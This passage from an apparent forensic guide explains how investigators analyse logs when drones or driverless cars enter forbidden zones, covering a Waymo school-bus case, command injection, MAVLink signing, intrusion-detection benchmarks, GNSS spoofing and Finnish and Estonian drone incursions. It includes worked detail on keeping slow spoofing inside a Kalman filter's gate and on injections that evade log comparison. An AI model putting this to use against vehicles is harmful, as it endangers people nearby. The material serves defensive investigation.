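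The earlier cause was a software defect, which Waymo described in a recall filed on December 10, 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says the cars would stop or begin to stop for a school bus, then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo's cars had long had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as an obstruction to the bus or another priority vehicle and moved the car on.

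Both functions had a sensible purpose, and the defect came from combining them. Waymo traced the first known case to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded. Waymo found that event, which had not led to a citation, through its own monitoring. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such events, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

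On January 12, 2026, eight weeks after the last of those updates, a Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the westbound bus stopped on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m. with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car, heading east with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle passed while it waited for an answer. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, followed by the vehicle behind it.

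With the recall defect, tracing the movement backwards ends at the planner, which put the flow of traffic ahead of the duty to wait. A company log should show that the car detected the bus and that the planner decided to clear the way without needing an answer from a person. In the January case, the trace runs through the car's request to a person and the wrong reply it received. The recall remedy could not have prevented this, because it changed how the software weighed blocking traffic against waiting and did not stop an assistant from giving the car false information.

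The headline of School Bus Fleet's trade report *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the evidence. The NTSB published a preliminary account on March 3 and had not determined a probable cause. The assistant's wrong answer clearly contributed to the illegal pass, but the software is also open to question, because the car had stopped correctly and still needed to ask about a bus with flashing lights. Waymo has said that its cars can reject an assistant's advice, so investigators should also ask why this one accepted it.

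The wording of the question may have contributed. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was one with its signals off. To learn which the assistant meant, investigators need the images on the assistant's screen, the times of the request and the reply, and an interview. The cameras on the bus recorded the cars that passed but could not record this evidence.

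### Mistake or intent

A command log shows what somebody did with the controls, but the same entries can come from a mistake or a plan. All eight lines of the invented log could be the same if the pilot had switched off the transmitter knowing that the failsafe would fly the drone across the closed block. The assistant's "No" would also look the same in Waymo's log whether it came from a careless glance, a poor image or a slip of the finger. Nothing published about the case suggests that the assistant gave the wrong answer deliberately.

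Some log entries suggest that the pilot meant to enter the zone. ArduPilot logs when a fence is turned off, and if somebody used a switch or a ground station to do it, the log can show which. Turning off the fence a minute before crossing it is evidence of intent, although pilots also turn off fences that interfere with legal flights. A mission with waypoints inside the zone is stronger evidence, and so are earlier flights that stopped just short of the boundary. The pilot's messages, purchases and later actions can matter as much as the flight data.

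In the New York case, the NTSB said the pilot intentionally flew the drone out of his sight. That does not establish whether he also meant to enter restricted airspace. Five days after the collision he bought another DJI drone, which fits his account that he thought the old one had fallen into the sea.

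## Commands the operator did not send

A trace that ends at a command does not show who sent it. In command injection, a vehicle accepts a command that its authorised operator did not send. An investigator tests for it by comparing the vehicle's log with the operator's record.

### Comparing sent with received

The investigator lists the commands the control station logged as sent and those the drone logged as received, and aligns both lists to one clock. He then matches each received command to a sent one and examines any that remain unmatched.

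Suppose a drone on patrol outside an airport fence turns and crosses into the airport at 10:07:12. The pilot says he did nothing. Both logs are already in UTC.

| Command | Control station sent | Drone received | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take off | 10:02:14.30 | 10:02:14.42 | 0.12 s |
| Start mission | 10:02:40.10 | 10:02:40.21 | 0.11 s |
| Hold position | 10:06:51.10 | 10:06:51.23 | 0.13 s |
| Fly to a point inside the airport | no entry | 10:07:03.55 | |
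| Return home | 10:07:09.80 | no entry | |

The first three commands match. If the radio delay is at most 0.3 seconds and the clocks agree to within 0.2 seconds, the station would have sent the fourth between 10:07:03.05 and 10:07:03.75, but it logged nothing then. The fifth row shows a command that the pilot sent but the drone never received. That usually means a weak radio link and is not, on its own, evidence of an intruder.

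Stick movements are harder to compare because they reach the drone many times a second, so the investigator has to match the curve in the transmitter's log against the curve in the drone's log. Many handheld transmitters keep no log, which leaves only the drone's curve.

### Innocent explanations for a mismatch

The station may have sent the fourth command and failed to log it, for example because the app froze. Control stations usually send a short "heartbeat" message about once a second. If the station's log has heartbeats through 10:07:03, a gap in the log is unlikely.

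The command may have come from a second authorised station, such as a supervisor's tablet, or from a companion computer, a small onboard computer that handles jobs such as obstacle avoidance and passes instructions to the flight controller by cable. Both may keep their own logs, and the investigator should ask for those before suspecting an attack.

A controller with a worn button can send a command that nobody intended, but the station would normally log it as sent, so the two lists would still match. Transmission errors could also, in principle, turn one message into a different command. MAVLink ends each message with a 16-bit checksum, which about one garbled message in 65,536 would pass by chance. That message would also have to form a valid command with coordinates inside the airport.

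A clock error shifts every pair by the same amount, so if the station's clock had been 30 seconds fast, none of the commands would have matched. Here three match to within 0.02 seconds. Only a sudden clock correction in mid-flight could explain the unmatched fourth, and that would leave a jump in the log's timestamps.

### Signs of a second transmitter

If none of these explanations fits, the investigator looks for traces of another sender. Each MAVLink message includes a sender ID and a sequence number that rises by one with each message. Two transmitters using the same sender ID produce two interleaved counts, such as 211, 212, 57, 213, 58. Lost messages leave gaps in a count but do not make it jump back and forth. An unfamiliar sender ID is weaker evidence, because a forgotten second tablet would probably have one.

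Signal strength can help too. Received power falls roughly with the square of distance, so a transmitter 100 metres away arrives about 100 times (20 decibels) stronger than an equally powerful one 1,000 metres away. A jump of that size for a single message is suspicious, although signal strength can also swing widely when a drone banks and its antenna turns.

The most useful sign may be whether the drone still had the pilot's signal when the command arrived. If the drone's log shows that it had lost the signal by 10:07:02, the command that arrived a second and a half later very probably came from someone else. If it lost the signal only after that command, the missing return-home command could mean that someone was jamming the pilot's signal, or that the drone had flown behind a hangar.

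### What a signature adds

Message signing lets a drone check that a command came from somebody who holds a secret key. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the control station and the drone both store the same 32-byte key. The sender adds 13 bytes to each message: a number for the radio link, a time stamp, and a 48-bit code. To make the code, the sender computes a SHA-256 hash of the key, the message, the link number and the time stamp, and keeps the first 48 bits. A random guess at the code has about a 1 in 280 trillion chance of being right.

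The receiver discards a signed message if the code is wrong, or if the time stamp is older than that of the last message in the same stream or more than a minute behind the receiver's clock. The time rules stop someone from resending a recorded command later.

| Message in the drone's record | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid signature, and the station logged it as sent | An authorised command, or a compromised station |
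| Valid signature, but the station has no entry | A lost log entry, another holder of the key, or a stolen key |
| Wrong signature, rejected | An attempted attack or a configuration fault; this message did not move the drone |
| No signature, accepted | Signing was off, or the drone exempts that kind of message or link |

Messages can fail signature checks for ordinary reasons. In the ArduPilot forum thread *Dropping signed packets on transports that don't guarantee packet order*, developers discuss genuine messages that the software discards because they arrive out of order. In another thread, *Mavlink signing / autopilot doesn't pass on signed broadcast messages*, a user reports that a ground station and an onboard computer stopped receiving each other's messages once signing was on, although all the devices had the same key. A burst of rejected messages is therefore a reason to check the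 setup as well as look for an attacker.

Signing is less useful in practice than in theory. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* says that it is off by default, so many logs will contain no signature evidence. Even with signing on, PX4 accepts three kinds of message unsigned, including reports of nearby aircraft. Anyone who can remove the memory card can read the key. PX4 also warns that the stored time stamp usually reverts to an old value after a restart, because owners switch off the drone by pulling the battery, so a valid signature early in a flight is weaker proof that the command was new.

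Both ends of a MAVLink connection share one signing key, so a signature cannot show which end produced it, or which of several people with the key did. MAVLink's documentation also recommends removing signatures from telemetry logs so that an attacker cannot collect them. An examiner who later receives such a log can't recheck the signatures and has to rely on the drone having checked them at the time.

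### When the two logs agree

Comparing the station's log with the drone's won't expose a false command sent through the operator's station. An attacker who has stolen a password or planted malicious software on the pilot's tablet can make the station send the command. The station logs it as sent, the drone logs it as received, and the signature is valid. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) describes a similar attack on drones that get their plans from online services, in which someone with a stolen access key alters the mission before the drone receives it.

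The investigator then has to trace where the command came from. Login records may show a session from a city where the pilot was not. The tablet may contain software that the pilot did not install, or its records may show that nobody touched the screen at 10:07:03. Without such evidence, the investigator cannot tell from the two logs whether someone hijacked the station or the pilot is lying.

The command may also look harmless. MAVLink defines more than 300 commands, and some change flight settings. According to *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025), earlier research showed that seemingly benign commands can crash a drone or make it misbehave, and that such commands are very hard for monitoring software to detect. An investigator should therefore check every settings change during the flight as well as the last command before the crossing.

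Altered firmware (the software stored in the flight controller) is worse, because it can leave a command out of the log or write one that never arrived. A hash chain would not help, since the altered software would write the chain as well. Examiners can copy the firmware from the chip and compare its hash with that of the official release. They can also compare the onboard log with records made elsewhere, and the traffic-management survey suggests using Remote ID and the traffic service's data. This can expose a log edited after the flight, but all three may contain the same false data from an altered flight controller.

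A recording of the radio traffic would be independent of the logs at both ends of the link. *A Passive Software-Radio Ground Station for 433 MHz UAV Telemetry* (2026) shows that an outside receiver can decode a common type of drone telemetry link. If an airport had such a receiver running, its recording could include the command at 10:07:03, regardless of what the two logs contained. The receiver could not read an encrypted link.

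### What cars must log and detect

An investigator can also compare the logs of a driverless car with those of its remote assistance centre. If the car received approval to drive past a closure and the centre has no record of sending it, the investigator looks for an intruder. If both logs contain the approval, the investigator checks who was logged in. The computers that steer and brake the car exchange messages over the CAN bus, an internal network with no built-in security, so a message there can be false even if every message from outside was genuine.

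UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires makers to detect and prevent cyberattacks on their vehicles. They must monitor vehicles after registration, be able to find attacks in vehicle data and logs, and provide "data forensic capability" for analysing attempted or successful attacks. At least once a year, they must report the results to the authority that approved the vehicle. The threats listed in the regulation include staff who abuse their access to the maker's servers, false messages on the CAN bus, falsified speed or mileage data, and deleted event logs.

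The regulation does not list the events that a car must log, whereas the EDR rules name each signal and its sampling rate. It requires vehicles to verify the messages they receive from outside, but makers need only consider measures to detect malicious messages on the internal network. Two approved cars could therefore leave very different evidence after the same attack. The regulation also binds makers only in countries that apply it, and the United States does not.

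A car can't store and send everything, so makers have to choose what to log. *From ECU to VSOC* (2025), on the diagnostic commands that workshops use, proposes logging invalid requests, such as one that arrives while the car is driving at high speed, and message flows that do not fit together. It also proposes logging each use of security-critical functions, so that the maker's security centre can judge whether the use made sense at that moment. Records of these uses are probably the most valuable to an investigator, since an attacker with stolen credentials makes valid requests.

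### Software that looks for attacks

Researchers have trained software to find attacks in such logs, and many report near-perfect scores. They have tested it almost entirely on attacks they staged or simulated.

In *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones*, Tufekci and Tunc (2026) attacked their home-built drone by radio. They ran normal flights and four kinds of attack (false satellite signals, altered commands, replayed commands and flooding with messages), ten times each, and logged about 500,000 MAVLink messages. A neural network given 20 messages at a time classified 98.08% of the test samples correctly, with a precision of 0.962.

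The software could have achieved those accuracy, precision and F1 scores while missing one kind of attack completely, if it labelled all of that small class, about 2% of the samples, as "normal" and classified everything else correctly. Tufekci and Tunc also give no separate false-alarm rate. Their drone produced roughly 75 messages a second, and the software made a new judgement every five messages, or about 9,000 in a ten-minute flight. If it were wrong about only 1% of normal samples, it would raise about 90 false alarms per flight.

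Scores are even higher for a drone's internal network. *Protocol-Aware Feature-Based Intrusion Detection System for UAVCAN Networks* used features of how messages were structured to detect attacks, and four kinds of model all had F1 scores above 99.6% across ten attack scenarios. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A high score on one dataset may not carry over to another vehicle.

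Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, tested five attack detectors on seven public datasets of CAN traffic from cars. One detector scored an F1 of 89% on a Renault Clio and 30% on an Opel Astra, although the attacks were identical. Its balanced accuracy on the Opel, the average of its accuracy on attacks and on normal traffic, was 50%, no better than guessing. Another detector scored 99.9% on a Volvo dataset and 23% on the Clio.

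Detection also depended heavily on the kind of attack. Two of the three detectors that Koltai and colleagues compared by attack type scored 86% and 94% on flooding, but none of the three scored above 51% on replayed messages or 14% on attacks that silence one of the car's computers. Flooding is obvious in a log, but somebody steering a car into a closed road would be more likely to use a few well-formed messages.

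False alarms were common in some tests. On one dataset, one detector caught about 80% of attacks at one of its settings, but fewer than one in five of its alarms were real.

The datasets explain part of the problem. One consists entirely of synthetic signals, and researchers added most of the attacks in the Opel and Renault data to traffic they had already recorded. For the popular Car-Hacking dataset, they attacked a stationary car but recorded the normal traffic while driving, so a detector could score well by detecting that the car was parked. *CANMentor* (2026), published in November, still relies on that dataset and one other, and simulates its hardest attacks, in which false messages replace the genuine ones.

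An investigator can use such software to decide which minute of a log to read first. An alarm from it is evidence of injection only after somebody has found the message and failed to match it to a sender.

### Who sent the command

Even clear evidence of injection usually doesn't identify the attacker. A wrong sequence number shows only that there was a second transmitter, and a stolen password shows only whose account the attacker used.

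*Organizational and Socio-Technical Challenges in UAV Incidents* (Grispos, Doctor and colleagues, 2026) reports on a focus group in which 14 US practitioners from government and industry described how hard it already is to trace the pilot of a rogue drone. Operators often discard their drones, cheap models keep no flight data, and people can build drones from untraceable parts. In those cases the police may at least have a drone to examine, but somebody who injects a command into another person's drone leaves only a radio signal, which is lost unless a receiver recorded it. Investigators may learn more by asking who gained from the entry, or who was waiting where the drone came down.

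They should also ask whether the pilot owned the second transmitter. A pilot who wanted to fly over the airport and blame a hacker could send the command from another device, and comparing the two logs would give the same result as in the table.

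## Position errors from sensor faults, jamming and false satellite signals

A drone or car can enter a forbidden zone even though every command it received was genuine and correct. A geofence compares the stored boundary with the position the vehicle's software has calculated. If that position is 200 metres too far south, a drone can be above a runway while its software finds no breach. The flight log will show a legal flight, because it contains the same calculated position. An investigator has to know how the software calculates position and which readings it discarded to find the error.

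### Predict, compare, correct

The state estimator is the software that combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of the vehicle's position, speed and attitude (its tilt and heading). PX4 and ArduPilot both use a form of Kalman filter, a standard method that also tracks how uncertain its estimate is.

The estimator starts from its last estimate and uses the measured acceleration and rotation to predict where the vehicle should be. Small errors build up quickly. If an accelerometer reads 0.05 metres per second squared too high, the predicted position is 90 metres out after a minute. The estimator therefore compares its prediction with each GNSS reading and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. The difference between the prediction and the reading is called the innovation.

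According to ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, the size of this correction depends on the assumed errors in the estimate and in the reading. A position reading can also correct the speed, the tilt and the gyroscope's bias, so a false position can spoil those estimates too.

Along one direction, the innovation is

ν = *z* − *x̂*

where *z* is the measured position and *x̂* the predicted one. OpenIMU's *Innovation / Measurement Error* gives the same subtraction for a whole set of readings at once. Some disagreement is normal, so the estimator works out how much to expect. The expected variance of the innovation is

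*S* = *P* + *R*

where *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* the variance of the reading. The estimator then calculates a test ratio,

ν² / (*g*²*S*)

and rejects the reading if the ratio is above 1. The gate, *g*, is the number of standard deviations that the estimator tolerates.

Suppose *P* is 5 m² and *R* is 4 m², so *S* is 9 m² and the standard deviation is 3 metres. With a gate of 5, the limit is 15 metres. If the GNSS position jumps to 40 metres from the prediction, the ratio is 1,600/225, or about 7.1, and the estimator rejects the reading. A reading 2 metres from the prediction gives a ratio of 4/225, or about 0.02, and the estimator accepts it.

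Logs may store this test in a different form. PX4's documentation describes the logged position ratio as the innovation divided by the limit, which is the square root of the ratio above. The same two readings would therefore appear as 2.7 and 0.13. The threshold is 1 in both forms. PX4's ratios normally stay below 0.5 apart from occasional spikes, and in this example 0.5 corresponds to a disagreement of 7.5 metres. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* gives values below 0.3 as typical in flight with good sensors.

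### When a rejected position wins

An estimator cannot reject GNSS readings indefinitely, because its prediction gets less accurate the longer it goes without them. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* explains that if a glitch lasts long enough, usually about 7 seconds, the estimator resets its position and velocity to the GNSS values. The reset makes sense if the prediction was wrong, but it makes the drone adopt a false position if the satellite signals were false.

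In the log, a persistent 40-metre jump therefore appears as several seconds of ratios above 1, then a 40-metre step in the estimated position, then ratios below 1 again. An examiner who looks only at the minute of the boundary crossing could miss it.

ArduPilot's failsafe may not respond to a false position that moves at a plausible speed. It triggers when any two of the measures for compass, position and velocity stay above a threshold for one second, and such a position may raise only one of them. When the failsafe triggers, a drone in an automatic mode lands by default. In ArduPilot's example flight log, external interference, probably from a nearby high-powered radio tower, raised the position and velocity measures above the threshold of 0.8, and the drone switched to landing.

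The log also saves the drone's settings, which affect how it responds to false signals. PX4's default setting is meant for places where GNSS is generally reliable, and it resets the drone's position estimate to the GNSS position if no other source of position is available. A second setting, meant for places where GNSS may be lost indefinitely, allows this reset only if the drone has no other source of position or speed. Two drones that differ only in this setting could therefore end up in different places after receiving the same false signals.

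PX4 cannot detect false signals that are already present when the drone starts up, because it has nothing to compare them with. An investigator should check that the first logged position matches the take-off location according to witnesses or photographs.

### Why a slow error leaves little trace

An attacker can stay well inside the gate by shifting the false position gradually. In the example, the estimator corrects its position by *P*/*S*, or five ninths, of each innovation. If the false position drifts away by 1.1 metres between readings, the innovation settles at 2 metres, because five ninths of that is 1.1 metres, which matches the drift. The ratio stays at about 0.02 however far the false position moves. At one reading a second, the position error grows by about 200 metres in three minutes.

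If a drone is hovering 150 metres south of a forbidden zone and an attacker makes its GNSS position drift south at 1.1 metres per second, the flight controller calculates that the drone is sliding south and flies it north. After about 135 seconds the drone crosses the boundary, but its log shows it hovering steadily at its setpoint, 150 metres outside the zone. The drone needs hardly any tilt to move at walking pace, so its motor outputs look much the same as they would if it were holding its place in a light wind.

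This example keeps *P* and *R* fixed and covers only position. A real estimator also compares speeds, so the attacker would have to build up the false speed gradually too. The attacker also needs to know roughly where the drone is and how it is moving, to start from a false position close to the true one. The slow attack is harder to carry out than a sudden jump, but it is less likely to show up in the innovations.

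### What each fault looks like in the log

The table lists typical signs.

| Cause | Satellite receiver | Test ratios | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor reception | Fewer satellites, some signals weak, worse reported accuracy | Position and velocity rise | Video shows buildings or trees close by |
| Compass or heading fault | Normal | Velocity rises once the drone moves; height normal | Logged heading differs from the direction in the video |
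| Vibration | Normal | Height rises as well as horizontal position; compass changes little | High vibration readings |
| Jamming | More noise, all signals weaker, then no position | Rise, then stay flat | Other receivers nearby also lose their position |
| Spoofing | Many satellites, good reported accuracy, sometimes a jump in time | A spike and a reset if sudden, near zero if slow | Radar, video or barometer disagrees |

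Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver loses them. Spoofing sends false signals that the receiver accepts as real. A spoofed receiver can therefore report excellent reception. It estimates its accuracy from the signals it receives, so a good figure shows only that those signals agree with one another.

Guides differ on what counts as poor reception. ArduPilot's *Diagnosing some common problems using Logs* treats fewer than 12 satellites as bad and warns about a horizontal dilution of precision (a measure of how much the satellites' layout in the sky magnifies errors) above 2.0. PX4 requires only six satellites and a reported horizontal error below 3 metres, so a drone with nine satellites could pass PX4's check but have too few by ArduPilot's guide. A sudden change in these values at the moment the position shifts is more informative than their level.

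PX4 can log the receiver's noise level, the setting of its automatic gain control (the amplifier that adjusts to the strength of incoming signals) and separate states for jamming and spoofing. Both states default to 0, meaning "unknown". Only 1 means that the receiver checked and detected no problem, so a column of zeros is not evidence of a clean signal.

When GNSS data stop, the position and velocity innovations go flat. In PX4's example, a simulated flight, the receiver lost its signal at 73 seconds. Ten seconds later the estimator fell back on the last known position, and the position innovations began to change again. A reader of the graph could easily think the signal had returned.

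#### Compass faults

A heading error becomes apparent when the drone moves. If the heading is wrong by 30 degrees, the estimator predicts movement in a direction 30 degrees off. Without correction, the predicted velocity would differ from the GNSS velocity by up to 5.2 metres per second as the drone speeds up to 10 metres per second. At a hover the two velocities agree. PX4 can also estimate the heading from the satellite velocity. If its checks indicate that the compass is wrong, it resets the heading and sends the ground station an "emergency yaw reset" message, which is strong evidence of a compass problem.

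#### Time and outside evidence

Satellite signals carry the time as well as the position. A receiver that accepts false signals may also accept a false time, especially if the signals come from a cheap transmitter that plays back a file prepared earlier. The investigator can check for this by subtracting the flight controller's time since power-on from the satellite time throughout the flight. The difference should be constant apart from a slow drift. Once the receiver has had its first good position, ordinary poor reception would not usually cause a sudden change of three seconds, so such a change needs another explanation.

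The barometer can reveal false satellite signals only if the attacker gets the height wrong. The best evidence of a false horizontal position comes from a source that doesn't use satellites, such as an outside radar track or the drone's own video. If the log puts the drone 150 metres south of an airport at 10:07 and its camera shows runway markings directly below, the logged position was false, even if the navigation filter's innovations were small. Remote ID does not help, since it normally repeats the position from the drone's own receiver.

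### Causes that are hard to tell apart

A log often shows that the position was wrong but not why. Jamming and accidental interference are the hardest causes to tell apart, because a radio tower can produce the same noise as a hostile transmitter. A drone's own electronics can also interfere with its receiver. An airport or telecoms authority may have recorded interference in the area at the same time. Without such a record, investigators can rarely establish intent from the log.

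A sudden spoofing attack can resemble a reflection from a tall building, which lengthens the signal's path and shifts the calculated position. Reflections usually affect some satellites' signals more than others and change as the drone moves. If the log stores only the calculated position, without data for each satellite, the investigator may be unable to tell them apart.

Slow spoofing can look like a normal flight or like one on which the estimator drifted without GNSS. Drift is easier to rule out, because the log normally shows whether the estimator was using satellite readings. An attacker may also combine jamming and spoofing, first jamming the receiver to make it search for signals again and then supplying false ones.

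Several alarms can have one ordinary cause. *RESAM* (Al Islam, Ma and colleagues, 2022) examines how drone users and experts diagnosed problems on ArduPilot and PX4 forums. In one case, a user saw successive warnings about poor satellite geometry, a height mismatch and an unhealthy gyroscope, and the experts traced all three to the power supply.

Al Islam and colleagues sorted 211 diagnosed problems, of which 43 were mechanical failures, 41 were excessive vibration, 36 were compass interference or failure, and 13 were GPS failures. These figures come from keyword searches of posts by people who wanted help, so they are not failure rates, but they are still a reason to check the power supply and the compass before suspecting an attacker.

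#### Position errors on the road

Driverless cars can check their position against more sources than most drones can. Wheel sensors measure how far the car has travelled, and its software compares kerbs, poles and lane markings detected by cameras and laser scanners with a stored map. A satellite position that drifted at 1.1 metres per second would soon show the car on the pavement, and the operator's log should record the mismatch with the map-based position.

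A car can enter a forbidden zone with a much smaller position error than a drone can. One lane is about 3.5 metres wide, and a 3.5-metre error has a ratio of only 0.05 with the gate in the example above. Construction zones also make it harder to check a position, because workers may have moved the lane markings and barriers that the software would match with its map. Camera images usually show afterwards which lane the car was in.

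### Tests of spoofing detection

Recent research looks for evidence of spoofing other than the innovation. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (November 2026) covers attacks that mislead a whole group of drones. Real satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, so their signals reach neighbouring drones from almost the same direction. A transmitter on the ground is much closer, so the method looks for differences in signal delay and frequency between drones that satellites would not produce.

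If three drones are flying 20 metres apart and an attacker shifts all their calculated positions 50 metres north, the calculated distances between them are still 20 metres, so a detector that only compares the drones with one another will not detect the attack. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this a structural blind spot and proposes absolute anchors, which tie the group's position to something outside it. An investigator therefore cannot use agreement between two drones' logs to confirm their positions if the same transmitter could have reached both.

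Tufekci and Tunc's accuracy figure combines results for false satellite signals, three other attacks and normal flight, so it does not show the error rate for false satellite signals alone.

Signal strength can also help reveal false signals. Tilting an antenna strengthens the signals from some real satellites and weakens others, because the satellites are spread across the sky. False signals usually all come from one place. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) compared signal strengths with the antenna at different angles and found an unnatural symmetry under spoofing. The method needs only the signal strengths and satellite data that ordinary receivers already provide. An investigator could look for the same pattern in the log of a drone that banked during the suspected attack, if the log recorded each satellite's signal strength.

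*Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2025) describes a way to detect slow spoofing attacks on drones whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. Such a controller continually estimates how well the flight will go from its present situation. Panda and Guo watched for sudden changes in the pattern of this estimate, and detected slow attacks early that conventional detectors missed. The method is hard to apply after an incident because a standard PX4 or ArduPilot drone does not calculate that estimate.

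*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) describes a field test in which false GPS signals sent a small unmanned helicopter into a descent, and a safety pilot took manual control before it hit the ground. There is much less evidence about how well spoofing detectors work outside the laboratory. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* notes that machine-learning detectors lack representative training data and are difficult to validate in real flight.

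The chance that a spoofing alarm is correct depends on how common spoofing is in the area. Suppose a detector flags 90% of spoofed flights and 2% of the rest. If one in 100 stray flights involves spoofing, about 31% of the alarms are correct. If half of stray flights involve spoofing, about 98% are correct. Independent evidence of interference in the area can therefore matter more than the detector's accuracy.

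### Four drones in Finland

Four Ukrainian military drones came down in south-eastern Finland in March and April 2026. Three landed in late March, near Kouvola, near Luumäki and on a frozen lake in Parikkala, and the fourth was found in Iitti in April. On March 29, when the investigation had only just begun, Prime Minister Petteri Orpo suggested that Russian jamming might have sent the drones off course, according to DW.

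The investigators reached much the same conclusion five months later. Finnish police and border guards jointly announced on September 9 that strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, together with the weather, had thrown the drones off course (Lehto 2026, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*). They said the drones came from Ukraine and had not been aimed at Finland. The prosecutor closed the cases without finding grounds for criminal liability.

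A fixed-wing drone that loses satellite positioning (GNSS) can plausibly drift far off course, because its motion sensors, compass and any airspeed sensor do not measure crosswind directly. If it flies 100 kilometres at 40 metres per second in a crosswind of 8 metres per second without correcting for it, it ends up 20 kilometres to one side. The PX4 autopilot software can estimate the wind while GNSS is working and use that estimate after the signal is lost, which reduces the drift until the wind changes.

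#### What the investigators published

There is good evidence of interference in the region. Finland's transport and communications agency, Traficom, publishes statistics on it in *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland* (2024, last updated May 2026). Traficom's *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* says that interference rarely causes problems at ground level, except very close to the eastern border and on the coast of the eastern Gulf of Finland. The investigators said jamming was present at the time of the flights, but neither account of their announcement states how strong it was or at what hours it occurred.

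The evidence that jamming moved these particular drones is thinner. Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026), a Finnish news report, quotes the border guard's lead investigator, Jyri Siitari, as saying that his team had traced the drones' route over the Gulf of Finland. They did not know exactly where in Ukraine the drones had been launched, or how, and Ukraine does not share such information. They therefore probably did not have the planned route either, and without it they could not measure how far the drones had strayed. The Finnish wording is also cautious, presenting the effect of interference and weather on the drones' navigation as the investigators' assessment.

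Demokraatti describes the interference as *häirintä*, a Finnish word that can cover interference in general, while the English statement uses "jamming". Neither version rules out that some of the signals were false, and such spoofing could also have moved the drones. Investigators would need different evidence from the drones' memory to identify spoofing.

Neither Lehto nor Demokraatti mentions any data from the drones' flight controllers. One drone exploded when it hit trees, and the authorities blew up the other three to make them safe. That was reasonable, since the drones carried several kilograms of explosives, but it may have destroyed the best record of what happened.

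Police first identified the Kouvola drone as an AN-196, according to DW. Defence24 gives that model a wingspan of 6.7 metres and a range of at least 1,000 kilometres. Investigators later found that the drones were a smaller type called Vendetta, about two metres by two, which Defence24 says has a range of about 700 kilometres. The nearest part of Ukraine is roughly 1,000 kilometres from Kouvola, so either the range estimate is too low or the drones took off from somewhere closer. The published findings do not resolve this.

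Jamming and wind are still the most likely explanation. Four drones of one type came down in the same part of Finland within weeks of each other, next to an area with known interference, and nobody has offered evidence that they were aimed there. However, the public evidence covers only the drones' route over the Gulf and conditions in the area, and includes no readings from the aircraft themselves.

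#### Estonia's open cases

Estonian officials were less certain about the cause of similar incidents. Defence minister Martin Herem said that Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). He listed human or technical errors in setting routes, Russian electronic interference and damage from air defences as possible causes.

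Herem saw no reason to doubt Ukraine's statement that it had not deliberately routed drones through Estonia, since thousands had attacked nearby targets in Russia over the same period. This is reasonable evidence against intent, and it also suggests that interference alone does not fully explain the incursions. Many of those drones presumably flew through the same interference without entering Estonia. The ones that did enter may have met stronger wind, flown closer to the border or started with a wrong route.

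One of the drones hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant on March 25. The Estonian general Riivo Valge said it was most likely a stray Ukrainian drone, as ERR News' *EDF commander* reports. In October, prosecutors closed the case without establishing where the drone came from, because the collision and explosion had destroyed too much of it and the opinions of Ukrainian experts did not settle the matter, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026). The prosecutors found no grounds to believe that it was a deliberate attack on Estonia.

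Estonia's radars could have filled some of the gaps, but they detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. Officials still do not know when the drone found wrecked near Aakre in August entered the country. They also have no confirmed explanation for another drone, which flew over Lithuania and Latvia before arriving near Krabi on November 11.

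## Failures of parts and of control software

If a drone's log survives and its positions agree with outside evidence, an investigator can compare the motion its flight controller called for with its actual motion. This is the main way to tell whether a part failed or the drone was working and went where its commands or software sent it.

### Desired against actual motion

A flight controller works out its motor commands in stages. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *From Control Model to Program*, model each stage as a small controller that tries to reduce an error,

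*e* = *r* − *x*

where *r* is the desired value, or setpoint, and *x* the actual one. The position stage turns its error into a desired speed, and the velocity stage turns the speed error into a desired acceleration. The software converts that acceleration into a tilt, since a drone moves sideways by leaning. To accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, it has to lean about 11.5 degrees. The last stages turn the tilt error into motor commands.

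A fault usually affects one stage first and spreads to the others, so the investigator plots each pair of desired and actual values and looks for the pair that diverges first. The same method works on a driverless car. If the car followed its planned path between the cones to within a few centimetres, the steering and brakes worked, and the investigator examines the planner next.

### A failing motor and a gust

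Suppose a quadcopter is hovering 5 metres to the left of a forbidden zone and ends up inside it. The table gives two invented logs of the event. Motor outputs run from about 1,000 (stopped) to 2,000 (full power), and a positive roll is a lean to the right.

| Case | Time | Motor 1 | Average of other motors | Desired roll | Actual roll | Distance off target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
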